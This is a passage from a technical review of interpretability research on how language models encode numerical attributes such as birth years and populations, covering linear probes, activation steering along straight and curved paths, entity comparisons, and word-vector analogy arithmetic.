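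In the text of their paper, Heinzerling and Inui report a mean effect on the target property of 0.85 and a mean side effect of 0.58 for the 13B model, compared with 0.65 and 0.53 for the 7B model. They suggest from this that the larger model keeps properties further apart. But in the printed matrix for the 13B model, the nine target effects average only 0.74, and the mean side effect is 0.57. The matrix for the 7B model matches the text to within 0.01. In the printed values, target effects exceed side effects by an average of 0.16 in the larger model and 0.13 in the smaller one, so there is little sign that the larger model separates the properties better.

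Rank correlation ignores the size of a change, so it can make side effects look larger than they are. If an edit moved the birth year by a century and the death year by five years, both could have a rank correlation of 1.

Some side effects may be desirable. If Newton had been born a century later, he would also have died later, and a model that changed only his birth year would give him an absurd lifespan. But real correlations can't explain why birth-year edits affect a town's stated elevation, because a town has no birth year. In the 13B matrix, leaving out founding dates, the mean side effect is 0.70 between two dates in a person's life, 0.55 between two properties of places, and 0.56 between a property of people and a property of places. Real correlations may explain why the effect is stronger among dates, but most of the effect is present without them.

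Heinzerling and Inui propose that properties share a direction for "small" and "large", which the model converts into a year or a population depending on the question. They leave open whether an edit that shifts a year by 100 would shift an elevation by 100 metres or by an amount that is large for elevations, such as 1,000 metres. All 72 side effects in the 13B matrix are positive, including those between latitude and population, which are negatively correlated across real places. This fits a shared direction if each side effect averages the entities' correlations with their signs kept, as the paper's formula implies. If the absolute values were averaged instead, even a random direction could score well above zero.

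The directions may also be poorly separated because of how PLS finds them. The first component for birth year includes anything else that tends to differ between people born early and late. Pushing along it may make Popper more like a film star as well as born later, and the change in career could then affect his stated death year even if the model stores the two dates separately. Pushing the same distance along random directions would be a useful comparison, since any large enough disturbance may shift the answers.

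### A study of confounded attributes

In November 2025, Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues studied this problem in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*. They trained a PLS probe on one property, applied it to another, and compared the results with the real correlations between the two, without editing activations. They tested two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen2.5 models on 402 people and 777 places for which every property was known.

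Birth year and the year a person started work have a rank correlation of 0.98 in their larger sample from Wikidata, so a probe for either should predict the other. To separate them, Takagi and colleagues used partial correlation, which measures how closely a probe's predictions follow one property after allowing for a second. Let $a$ be the correlation of the predictions with the first property, $b$ their correlation with the second, and $c$ the correlation between the two properties. The partial correlation for the first property is then

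$$\frac{a - bc}{\sqrt{(1 - b^2)(1 - c^2)}}$$

If a probe's predictions correlate at 0.9 with both birth year and start of work, the partial correlation for birth year is only about 0.21, because the two dates share nearly all the variation that the probe predicts correctly. Partial correlations are therefore normally low for such closely related dates, and how they compare with each other matters more than their size.

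In Llama 3.1 8B, the birth-year probe had a partial correlation above 0.3 with birth year and below 0.2 with the start of work. The probe for the start of work also tracked birth year more closely, with a partial correlation above 0.4, compared with below 0.2 for its own property. It predicted birth year better than the birth-year probe did. Similarly, the population probe mostly tracked population, while the area probe also picked up a fair amount of population. Takagi and colleagues suggest that models store well-known properties more strongly, and that less familiar ones get mixed up with them.

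This is evidence that some pairs of properties are poorly separated. Many of the correlations between properties were also stronger in the probes' predictions than in reality, which fits the researchers' view that properties share a representation of magnitude. But they didn't find one subspace that represents the size of every quantity. In Llama 3.1 8B, the absolute correlation averaged 0.82 when a probe predicted its own property and 0.25 when it predicted another. The corresponding averages for edits to Llama 2 13B were much closer, at 0.74 and 0.57. The models and measures differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that editing a property disturbs others more than the probe results would lead one to expect.

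Takagi and colleagues also changed the numbers in the prompt. Before asking for the area of Sapporo, for example, they listed the areas of several other cities. The model's answers shifted towards the average of these examples, more so with more examples and in smaller models. The value that a PLS probe read at the question mark shifted too. In the larger models, less of this internal shift carried over to the answer, which is another reason to check the answer as well as the probe.

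### Single neurons for time and place

Gurnee and Tegmark had earlier looked for individual neurons that use the probe's direction. A neuron is one unit in a feed-forward block that computes a weighted sum of the residual stream and, depending on the result, adds some multiple of a fixed vector back to the stream. They searched for neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe for dates or coordinates. The activation of one neuron in layer 19 of Llama 2 7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Nobody had trained the neuron on date labels, so the model must have learned this sensitivity while learning to predict text.

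To test the neuron's influence, the researchers gave the model a title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", so the next token had to supply the decade. They held the neuron at a fixed value on every token and repeated this with a range of values. The most likely decade changed for each of the three famous works they tested, a song, a film and a book.

The neuron can clearly affect dates in the output. But the experiment fixed its value on every token, including the final "19", so the edit may have directly changed the choice of the next digit without changing the date the model had stored for the song. Editing only the tokens of the title would be a cleaner test of whether the neuron affects the stored date.

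They also set four neurons to zero, one at a time, and for each listed the ten places in Wikipedia text where the model's prediction of the next token worsened most. With one of the space neurons set to zero, the probability of "Europe" after a description of Mount Etna as "one of the tallest active volcanoes in" fell to about a seventh (the loss rose by 1.97). For the time neuron in layer 19, only two of the ten places involved a digit of a year. Most of the others were titles of songs and albums, where the date could help narrow the options. The lists contain only the most extreme cases, so they don't show how much the neurons matter in ordinary text.

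### When the representation curves

All of these edits move entity vectors in a straight line. That can go wrong if the model arranges dates along a curve, as in the earlier example where a song's date appears in the activation as $(t, t^2)$. A song from 1950 is at (−1, 1), one from 1985 is at (0, 0), and one from 2020 is at (1, 1). The midpoint of the straight line between the 1950 and 2020 songs is (0, 1). A probe with weights (1, 0) dates this point to 1985, so the edit appears to have worked, but no real song is there. A later layer that recognises the 1980s by a low second number would receive the value it normally gets for 1950 or 2020.

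In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and its predictions for the next number came to match the curve's mean and spread. As they varied the mean from 300 to 700 with a standard deviation of 100, the model's activations traced a curved path. Moving the activations halfway along the straight line from the average for 300 to the average for 700 shifted the predicted mean to about 500, but also made the predictions far more spread out. Following the curved path kept the spread much closer to 100. A probe trained to tell means of 300 and 350 apart also got worse at distinguishing neighbouring means further from that range, so no single direction worked across the whole scale.

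Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared moving activations along straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B. They used simple sums with days, months, letters and ages, such as "Alice is 7, Bob is 5 years older. How old is Bob?" They averaged the activations for each answer, fitted a smooth curve through the averages, and moved the activations from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, probability shifted through neighbouring answers in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between answers that weren't neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any valid answer.

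The table shows how far the output strayed from the model's normal answers over the whole path. Lower is better.

| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curve has an advantage because it passes close to average activations from normal use, while the straight line uses only its two ends. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore also chose a sequence of normal outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. These activations were closer to the curve than to the straight line. The match was weakest for ages, with an R² of 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the straight line.

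*Curveball Steering* (2026) reports a more general problem, which is that the best direction for a given change varies across activation space. Its method uses a nonlinear version of PCA to adapt the direction and size of the push to the starting point. This usually worked better than a fixed direction, but it did worse at, for example, making a model more corrigible (willing to accept correction).

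These experiments involve numbers in the prompt, the results of sums or a model's general behaviour, so they don't show that stored birth years lie on a curve. Wurgaft and colleagues also edited layer 28 of 32, where the model is close to giving its answer, while Heinzerling and Inui edited names less than a third of the way through. Still, Heinzerling and Inui suspect that pushing activations along one dimension is too simple, because their probes needed several components to predict a property well. A curve could explain some of the jumps in Popper's birth year, but so could the model's tendency to give common numbers. If moving along a path fitted through the activations of people born in successive decades made the stated years change more evenly, that would be evidence for a curve.

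## Comparing two entities by their quantities

As the toy example showed, a probe fitted to read death years can also answer "Who died first?", because its constant cancels when one reading is subtracted from the other. With weights $w$ and constant $b$, the readings for two people with activations $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ by

$$(w \cdot x_1 + b) - (w \cdot x_2 + b) = w \cdot (x_1 - x_2)$$

The sign gives the order of the deaths, and the size estimates the number of years between them. For Newton and Einstein, the toy probe gives −215 years, and the true difference is −228.

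### What a subtraction can and can't answer

Two probes on the same vector give a lifespan. If a birth-year probe reads 1650 for Newton and the death-year probe reads 1730, he lived for 80 years, against a true figure of 84. Both readings could be sixty years too late and the lifespan would still be 80. With ridge regression, the subtraction gives exactly the probe that a researcher would get by training on lifespans, because the weights depend linearly on the labels:

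$$w_{\text{death}} - w_{\text{birth}} = (A^TA + \lambda I)^{-1}A^T(y_{\text{death}} - y_{\text{birth}})$$

This requires fitting both probes on the same people with the same $\lambda$. Even then, the result may not be useful, because death years in a large dataset vary by centuries and lifespans by only a few decades. Two probes that each predict dates with a high R² can therefore have an R² near 0 for lifespan when combined.

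Other questions need a further, nonlinear step. A threshold on a weighted sum $u \cdot x_1 + t \cdot x_2 + c$ can't determine whether two people died within fifty years of each other, whether they died in the same century or whether their lives overlapped. The answer to all three questions is yes for Newton and Bach and for Einstein and Stravinsky, but no for Newton and Stravinsky and for Einstein and Bach. The scores for the first two pairs add up to the same total as the scores for the other two, since both totals use the same four vectors with the same weights. The first two scores therefore can't both be above a threshold while the other two are below it.

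The extra step is often small. Two simple neurons can turn the signed gap $g$ into the absolute gap by computing $\max(g, 0) + \max(-g, 0)$. The square of the gap would also work, and a bilinear score, which puts a matrix between two vectors, can supply the product of the two readings that appears in the square. Whether two people died in the same century doesn't depend on the gap alone. Deaths in 1799 and 1801 are two years apart but in different centuries, while deaths in 1701 and 1799 are in the same century, so each reading has to be converted to a century before the comparison.

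Overlapping lives take two comparisons. Newton's life overlapped with Einstein's only if Newton's birth came before Einstein's death and Einstein's birth came before Newton's death. The first condition holds, since 1643 is before 1955. The second fails, since 1879 is after 1727. Each comparison applies the death probe to one person and the birth probe to the other:

$$w_{\text{death}} \cdot x_1 - w_{\text{birth}} \cdot x_2 + b_{\text{death}} - b_{\text{birth}}$$

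Here the constants don't cancel, and the two vectors have different weights, so the difference $x_1 - x_2$ is no longer enough for the calculation. The lives overlap if this number and the one we get by swapping the two people are both positive.

### How the errors add up

Take a probe with a median error of 95 years, which lies between the 84 and 101 years that Barenholtz found for Llama 2 7B on different test sets. If the errors follow a normal distribution, half of them fall within 0.6745 standard deviations of zero. The standard deviation is then 95/0.6745, or about 141 years. If the errors for two people are also independent, their variances add, and the error of the difference has a standard deviation of

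$$\sqrt{141^2 + 141^2} \approx 199 \text{ years}$$

The probe orders two deaths correctly unless this error outweighs the true gap. For deaths 100 years apart, the gap is about half a standard deviation of the error, so the probe orders them correctly 69% of the time. The last column of the table shows the results if the two people's errors have a correlation of 0.5.

| Gap between deaths | Right order, independent errors | Right order, correlated errors |
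|---|---|---|
| 21 years (Curie and Einstein) | 54% | 56% |
| 50 years | 60% | 64% |
| 100 years | 69% | 76% |
| 228 years (Newton and Einstein) | 87% | 95% |

Errors affect questions about overlap more, because an error in either direction can break a true overlap. Suppose each person's birth and death readings are off by the same amount, so that lifespans come out right. Curie's life still overlaps with Einstein's if the readings shift hers by no more than 55 years earlier or 88 years later relative to his. If this relative shift has a standard deviation of 199 years, the readings overlap only about 28% of the time. The same probe would wrongly give an overlap between Newton's and Einstein's lives about 16% of the time.

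The probe's errors aren't normally distributed. The death years in Barenholtz's data have a standard deviation of about 450 years, and his Llama probe had an R² of 0.78, so its root-mean-square error is about 211 years. Normally distributed errors with a median size of 95 years would have a root-mean-square of 141 years. The gap must come from a minority of very large errors, many of them on ancient people. For well-documented modern figures such as Newton and Einstein, the probe probably gets the order right more than 87% of the time.

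The errors aren't independent either. A probe that dates people by the words that appear near their names may place two English physicists too late for the same reason, and the shared part of the error cancels in the subtraction. Ridge regression also pulls uncertain readings towards the mean, which narrows the gaps between them. And if a probe mostly sorts people into centuries, its accuracy on a pair depends on whether the two deaths fall in different centuries as well as on how many years apart they are. Counting how many test pairs are ordered correctly at each gap in years would avoid all these assumptions.

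A probe trained on the comparison itself may also be more accurate than subtracting two separate readings. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* tested this with pairs of numbers written in the prompt in different notations. Comparing separate readings worked less well when the numbers differed by less than a factor of two. A classifier trained to pick the larger number generally did better, and much better in four of seven open models. A third probe, which predicted the logarithm of the ratio from the last activation of the prompt, was more accurate than separate readings at every ratio. By the end of the prompt, the model has apparently done part of the comparison, and its result is more precise than what a probe can recover from the two magnitudes.

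### Editing one person in a comparison

El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, studied whether models use the directions for birth year, death year and latitude when they compare two entities. They took 5,000 entities from Wikidata and kept those whose values Llama 3 8B stated correctly. They then asked 5,000 yes-or-no questions about pairs, such as "Was Cristiano born prior to Messi?", in ten wordings.

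With the best wording, the model was right on 75.6% of the questions about births, 74.8% of those about deaths and 56.0% of those about latitude. Wording mattered a great deal, and on five of the ten versions of the death question the model scored within one percentage point of 50%. The model had stated every individual value correctly when asked for it, so looking up both values and comparing them would have given a nearly perfect score.

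El-Shangiti and colleagues then dropped the entities that the model had compared wrongly and fitted five-component PLS models to the activations at the last token of each name. R² was above 0.8 for all three properties, though the paper describes no separate test set for these fits. For the intervention, they left the first entity alone and pushed the last token of the second along the first PLS component, in one layer at a time. Their measure was the share of answers that changed:

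$$\text{EI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i) \neq f'(x_i)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the original model's answer and $f'$ is the edited model's. For births and deaths, pushing along the PLS direction changed clearly more answers than pushing along a random one. The effect appeared only in roughly the first half of the layers. In Mistral 7B, it peaked around layer 11 and disappeared by about layer 16. This would be expected if attention copies the relevant information from the name to later tokens in the middle layers, because changing the name's representation after that would no longer affect the answer.

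El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that models first extract the two values and then use the same linear directions to answer. The measure is too crude to show this, because it counts any changed answer as a success. For example, if a model correctly says "yes" when asked whether Newton was born before Einstein, pushing Einstein's activation towards later births should leave the answer unchanged, but a switch to "no" would count as a success. An edit that made the model answer "no" to every question would score about 50% on a balanced set.

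The random baseline shows only that the PLS direction disturbs the answers more than an arbitrary push does. But PLS favours directions along which activations vary a lot, and later layers may be more sensitive to such directions regardless of what they encode. This is a serious concern because Heinzerling and Inui found that pushing along a birth-year direction also shifts the stated elevation of towns. A better control would push along the direction for an unrelated property. El-Shangiti and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't explore how the results depend on the strength of the push.

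For latitude, the effect was close to that of the random direction. The paper suggests that the direction may not matter for this property, possibly because the model's answers were nearly random. Studying a model that can't do a comparison reveals little about how models do it. The same problem affects the paper's birth-year results for Qwen2.5 7B, which scored at most 58.1% on the comparison.

### When direct answers contradict the model's own numbers

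Models commonly state two dates correctly but compare them incorrectly. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open models to compare entities on ten attributes, including river length, city population and atomic number. They also asked each model for each value separately and ranked the pairs by those numbers. These rankings were consistently and substantially more accurate than the direct answers. The smallest models were barely more accurate than chance when asked to compare.

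The size of the gap depends partly on the scoring, which favours the numerical answers in two ways. When a reply contained several numbers, Lehmann and colleagues kept the one closest to the truth. They also took each value from the most confident of three wordings, while the score for direct answers averages over twelve prompts.

To find out what else drives the answers, Lehmann and colleagues selected questions so that four cues varied independently: which entity came first in the question, which was more popular, which had a word vector closer to words such as "largest", and which had the larger value by the model's own numbers. For each cue, they divided the model's accuracy when the cue favored the right answer by its accuracy when the cue favored the wrong one. For order of mention, this ratio was nearly 2 in Qwen3-1.7B. It was about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and about 1.05 to 1.15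 for the word vectors. For the model's own numbers, it grew with model size, to about 1.5 in the largest models.

Larger models were also more selective about when they followed the numbers. In OLMo2 and Qwen3 models with 32 billion parameters, the numbers tended to be further apart when the answer followed them than when it followed the surface cues. This is sensible because a noisy subtraction is more reliable when the gap is large. The smallest models showed almost no such pattern.

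Letting Qwen3 models reason before answering raised accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points. It didn't make the answers fully consistent with the numbers, partly because the numbers changed during reasoning. When asked directly, Qwen3-32B gave the height of Mount Davis as 2,160 metres, which would make it higher than Grand Colombier. While reasoning about which was lower, it gave 1,482 metres and correctly chose Mount Davis, whose true height is 979 metres. In other cases the model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it.

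These results suggest an explanation for El-Shangiti and colleagues' 75%. A model may subtract for some pairs and rely on fame or word order for others, so an experiment that pools all the pairs would measure a mixture of these strategies. Lehmann and colleagues looked only at outputs, so they can't tell whether a "numerical" answer came from a subtraction inside the model.

### Testing the direction of the change

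If a model compares noisy positions along a scale, items that lie further apart should be easier to compare. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* by asking models about familiar items, such as whether one US state has a larger population than another. Accuracy rose with the number of ranks between the items. When the order came only from statements in the prompt, such as who is taller than whom among people with arbitrary names, accuracy fell as that number grew, because the model had to chain more statements together. Fifteen of eighteen models showed both patterns.

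The rise in accuracy with distance is weaker evidence for an internal scale than it looks. Russin and colleagues chose the familiar items so that Qwen3-32B would be near chance on neighbours and near perfect on the most distant pairs. This choice partly produced the rise for that model. A model that compared states by fame instead of population could show the same rise, since states that differ more in population probably also differ more in fame.

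Their interventions are more informative. In Qwen3-32B, they found the direction that encodes an item's rank and erased it in every layer at every mention of the item. Accuracy on direct questions about familiar items fell, and most of the advantage for pairs far apart in rank disappeared. Erasing a random direction had little effect, so the model's direct answers depend on this direction. Accuracy after step-by-step reasoning from statements in the prompt stayed about the same, which fits the idea that such reasoning works differently.

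Russin and colleagues also inverted the positions, so that the most populous state sat where the least populous one had been. If the model subtracted positions, every gap would change sign, and a model that had been right 90% of the time would be right 10%. Inversion pushed accuracy below chance in small transformers they had trained from scratch, but not in Qwen3-32B, where distant pairs also didn't become harder than close ones. In prompts whose statements reversed the real ranking, writing an unrelated order along the direction shifted direct answers only slightly towards that unrelated order.

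El-Shangiti and colleagues count changed answers but don't run this kind of test, which the large model, Qwen3-32B, only partly passes. Russin and colleagues infer that conflicting information makes its answers more random instead of reversing them. One possible reason is that the model also stores the order outside the erased direction, so the inverted signal and the remaining correct one roughly cancel. Another is that the inverted activations are too unlike normal ones for later layers to use. In either case, it is safer to say that the direction contributes to the comparison than that it determines the result.

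### How a model compares numbers in the prompt

The comparison step itself is easier to trace when the numbers are in the prompt. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct pairs of two-digit numbers and asked for the maximum. An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number's magnitude to the position of the second, where the residual stream adds the two together:

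$$x = v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2)$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the numbers, $f_1$ and $f_2$ turn them into positions on a scale, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are two nearly perpendicular directions. The model adds the two resulting vectors. If both numbers lay along the same direction, the sum would be the same for 60 and 10 as for 10 and 60, so the order would be lost. With perpendicular directions such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and positions equal to the numbers, the sum for 60 and 10 is (60, 10). Later weights of (1, −1) subtract the second number from the first, and the result, 50, is positive because the first number is larger.

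The model compares the two numbers within smaller ranges instead of taking one difference over the whole range. Neurons in layer 14 respond to particular ranges of the two numbers or compare them within such a range, and neurons in layer 15 combine these local results into an overall answer. Hindupur and colleagues identified twelve neurons that make the comparison. When they held these neurons at their original values, moving the activation within the plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$ had much less effect on the answer.

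They also found that pushing towards a larger first number and a smaller second one made the model more likely to choose the first. The model computes the position of the larger number, not its value. When they copied activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model answered 3, because it now treated the first number as the larger one.

The layers match those in the earlier experiment on birth years in the same model, Qwen2.5 7B. The effect of El-Shangiti and colleagues' edits had one of its two peaks around layer 12, and the edits stopped working around layer 16, just after the layers where Hindupur and colleagues saw the comparison take place. The match would fit a model that recalls both birth years and passes them to the same mechanism. It could also be a coincidence, since attention may move information out of a name at about this depth for many tasks. Hindupur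 and colleagues note that El-Shangiti's study leaves the mechanism of comparison open.

A model can also compare two items part by part, without first reducing each to one magnitude. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) studied lengths with units. To compare 3 kilometres with 500 metres, a model could convert both to metres, or it could compare the numbers and the units separately and add the differences. In base-10 logarithms, the numbers differ by 0.48 − 2.70 = −2.22 and the units by 3, for a total of 0.78, so the first length is about six times the second. In Qwen3-4B-Base, edits to the number difference and the unit difference moved answers in the predicted direction more reliably than edits to a single overall length for each item. Models might compare dates in a similar way, by comparing centuries and years within the century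 separately, but this experiment didn't test dates.

The underlying scale is also better for some subjects than for others. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) looked for ordered directions in pretrained language models and found that adjectives of size, such as "enormous" and "gigantic", were more tightly ordered than digits or months. A method that compares birth years well may therefore do worse on latitudes, even in the same model.

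## Relations as differences between vectors

Vector arithmetic can also map one entity to another, such as a country to its capital. The simplest way is to add a fixed offset, which is the difference between two vectors, such as Paris minus France. If adding this offset to China's vector gives a vector close to Beijing's, the offset can represent the relation between a country and its capital.

### The parallelogram in static word vectors

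Offsets became famous through static word vectors, which this report discussed earlier as a baseline for probes. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced two fast ways of learning these vectors, later released as word2vec. In one, called skip-gram, a simple model uses each word's vector to predict the words up to ten places before and after it. Training adjusts the vectors to improve these predictions, so words that appear near similar words, such as "France" and "Italy", end up with similar vectors.

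Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, reported that each relation between words also has its own characteristic offset. In the standard example, king minus man plus woman lands near queen. Suppose that each vector has two numbers, the first for gender and the second for royalty. Let man be (−2, 1), woman (2, 1), king (−2, 4) and queen (2.2, 3.8). Then

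$$(-2, 4) - (-2, 1) + (2, 1) = (2, 4)$$

This point has a cosine similarity of 0.998 with queen, 0.80 with woman, 0.60 with king and 0 with man, so the answer is queen. The four words nearly form a parallelogram, because the step from man to woman is (4, 0) and the step from king to queen is (4.2, −0.2).

Mikolov and colleagues also subtracted the vector for "Einstein" from the vector for "scientist" and added the difference to the vectors for other names. This gave "painter" for Picasso, "violinist" for Mozart and "midfielder" for the footballer Messi. Mozart did play the violin, but "composer" would have been a better answer. If only exact matches counted, as in their own scoring, the table with these examples would score about 60%. Their best vectors scored 65.6% on a test of 19,544 questions. Averaging the differences from ten example pairs, instead of using one pair, raised accuracy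 by about ten percentage points.

The number of questions makes the test look broader than it is. For example, its roughly 2,500 questions about cities and states all come from a list of 68 American cities, paired in different ways.

### What the analogy test measures

Mikolov and colleagues excluded the three words in the question when they searched for the nearest word. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, included them. The nearest word was then the starting word in 93% of cases, as if king minus man plus woman gave king, and the second word of the example pair (here, woman) in another 5%. Without the exclusion, the method was therefore right at most 2% of the time.

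Excluding the question words can produce a correct answer from a useless offset, as an invented example shows. Let Einstein be (2, 6), scientist (3, 6), Picasso (6, 2), painter (6, 3) and violinist (4, 5). Adding the step from Einstein to scientist, (1, 0), to Picasso gives (7, 2). The nearest word is Picasso, with a cosine similarity of 0.999, followed by painter at 0.983 and violinist at 0.815. With the question words excluded, the answer is painter, because it was already close to Picasso. The true step from Picasso to painter, (0, 1), is at right angles to the one we added.

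Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, worked out how similar two offsets must be to succeed without the exclusion. Let $b$ be the starting word and $b^*$ the correct answer, both with length 1. Let $o_a$ be the offset from the example pair and $o_b = b^* - b$ the true one. The correct answer beats the starting word when $(b + o_a) \cdot (b^* - b)$ is positive, which means

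$$o_a \cdot o_b > 1 - b \cdot b^*$$

The right-hand side is half the squared length of $o_b$, so if the two offsets are equally long, their cosine similarity has to exceed 0.5 to pass the test. This is demanding, because unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions have a cosine close to 0. Offsets with a cosine of 0.3 would fail even though they are much more parallel than expected by chance. Linzen's 93% therefore shows that the test is a poor measure of regular offsets, which the vectors may still have.

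Linzen compared the offset method to simpler methods, excluding the words in each question as possible answers. For plurals, choosing the nearest neighbour of the starting word was right 70% of the time, and even subtracting the offset instead of adding it was right 45% of the time. Across all fourteen relations, the offset method averaged 60% and the nearest neighbour about 24%, so the offset does contribute something. But reversing the questions changed the scores, even though it changed only the sign of the offsets. Accuracy was 90% for finding a well-known country from its capital and 53% for finding the capital from the country.

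Fournier and colleagues also pointed out that an offset could represent "from countries to capitals" without representing which capital belongs to which country. If all countries lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, every offset from a country to a capital points in roughly the same direction, including the one from France to Beijing. To test whether offsets capture the pairing, they shuffled the pairs and measured how often two true offsets were more similar than two shuffled ones. A score of 0.5 means that the correct pairing makes no difference, and 1 means that the true offsets were always more similar.

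On a benchmark of forty relations, several popular sets of word vectors showed regular pairing, though the similarities between offsets were mostly small. Fournier and colleagues conclude that the analogy test is flawed but that some of the regularity is real. Much of the Einstein example could still come from a weaker effect, in which the offset only leads from names to professions and Picasso's own vector determines which profession is nearest.

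### Why co-occurrence produces parallelograms

Word2vec's training doesn't require parallel offsets, so they presumably come from the statistics of text. The older explanation is based on ratios in how often words appear near each other. Suppose that a word is eight times as likely to appear near "tiara" if it refers to royalty, and twice as likely if it refers to a woman. These invented numbers give the following table.

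| Word | Relative frequency near "tiara" | Base-2 logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | 0 |
| woman | 2 | 1 |
| king | 8 | 3 |
| queen | 16 | 4 |

With the frequencies, king minus man plus woman gives 9, which is far from 16. With the logarithms, it gives 3 − 0 + 1 = 4, which is exactly the base-2 logarithm of 16, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If the ratios match for every context word, the full lists of logarithms form an exact parallelogram. But this argument doesn't explain why the ratios should match, or why a vector with only a few hundred numbers should preserve the pattern.

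Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive both from a simple model of text. They give each word $i$ a list $\alpha_i$ of $d$ attributes, such as royal or not and female or not, coded as 1 or −1. Each attribute multiplies the probability that two words appear together by its own factor, independently of the others. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of two words is the logarithm of how much more often they appear together than they would by chance. In this model it is a sum with one term per attribute:

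$$\text{PMI}(i,j) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \left[\delta_k + \eta_k\left(\alpha_i^{(k)} + \alpha_j^{(k)}\right) + \gamma_k\, \alpha_i^{(k)} \alpha_j^{(k)}\right]$$

The constants $\delta_k$, $\eta_k$ and $\gamma_k$ depend on how strongly attribute $k$ affects co-occurrence. For any fixed context word $j$, the PMI is therefore a constant plus a weighted sum of word $i$'s attributes. Word vectors built from the PMI have the same form, so they need at most $d + 1$ dimensions. With eight attributes, nine dimensions are enough for all 256 possible words. Queen's attributes equal king's minus man's plus woman's, so the same equation holds for their vectors.

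Without the logarithm, the model also has directions for products of attributes, such as royal times female. Once the vectors have enough dimensions to include these directions, analogies no longer form parallelograms. Korchinski and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and found, as predicted, that vectors built from logarithms solved more analogies than those built from the raw ratios.

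The theory also explains the odd earlier finding that analogies still hold when researchers remove every pair such as king and queen from the co-occurrence data. Each attribute affects how a word co-occurs with thousands of others, so removing these pairs has little effect. Real attributes are surely not independent, but the model's parallelograms also persisted despite random noise and the removal of most of its words.

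### An additive step inside GPT-2

The theory for static vectors doesn't guarantee parallelograms in a language model, because the model's vectors pass through many layers. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for offsets in models from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to BLOOM, with 176 billion. Their three main tasks were naming capital cities, capitalising colour words and putting verbs in the past tense. Each prompt contained one worked example, such as the capital of France before a question about the capital of Poland.

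Applying the model's final matrix to the residual stream after each layer shows which token the model would predict if it stopped there. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, the top token for the Poland question was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on. The switch came when the feed-forward block in layer 19 added its output, $o_{19}$, to the residual stream. Other models also switched from the question's subject to the answer, at a similar relative depth.

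If $o_{19}$ works as an offset from country to capital, it should also map China to Beijing. Merullo and colleagues saved $o_{19}$ from the Poland prompt and ran the model on a repeating string of unrelated words, "table mug free China", which contains no cue to name a capital. They replaced the feed-forward outputs in the last six layers with the saved vector, and "Beijing" became the top prediction.

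In an average over all countries that gives most weight to high ranks, the correct capital rose from about tenth place to about third. It ranked first in 21.3% of cases. For about 37% of countries the edit had no real effect, and sometimes it produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. The vector for capitalisation produced the right word in 53.5% of cases, and the vector for past tense did so in 7.8%.

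This is good evidence that GPT-2 Medium can apply a relation by adding a vector, since the saved vector came from a prompt that didn't mention China. But the correct capital already ranked about tenth among roughly 50,000 tokens before the edit. A vector that promoted capitals in general would also have raised it, so the problem that Fournier and colleagues found in static vectors applies here too. Testing how much the edit raised the capitals of other countries would help show whether the vector applies the relation or only promotes capitals.

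The capitalisation vector behaves more clearly like an offset, because adding it turned "brown" into "Brown" and subtracting it made predictions lowercase. It also worked well in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, where the vectors for capital cities and past tenses had only weak effects.

The feed-forward blocks matter mainly when the model has to supply the answer from memory. When Merullo and colleagues removed 24 of them from BLOOM, accuracy on the colour task fell to 1% if the model had to produce the capitalised word, but dropped by only 17% if it could copy the answer from the prompt. Geva and colleagues describe a different route for recall, in which attention extracts a fact from an already enriched subject vector. Merullo and colleagues suggest that models use the addition when attention has copied a subject that earlier layers had not enriched.

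### Concept heads and token heads in Llama 2

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (November 2025) returned to the original word2vec questions in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, using activations from Llama 2 7B as the word vectors. An activation for "Athens" also holds information about spelling and grammar, which can make the arithmetic give the wrong answer. Suppose each vector has three numbers. The first distinguishes capitals from countries, the second identifies the country, and the third gives the position of the word's first letter in the alphabet. Let Greece be (0, 0, 7), Athens (2, 0, 1), China (0, 2, 3) and Beijing (2, 2, 2). Athens minus Greece plus China is then (2, 2, −3), which is closer to Athens than to Beijing. Without the third number, the result is (2, 2), which matches Beijing exactly.

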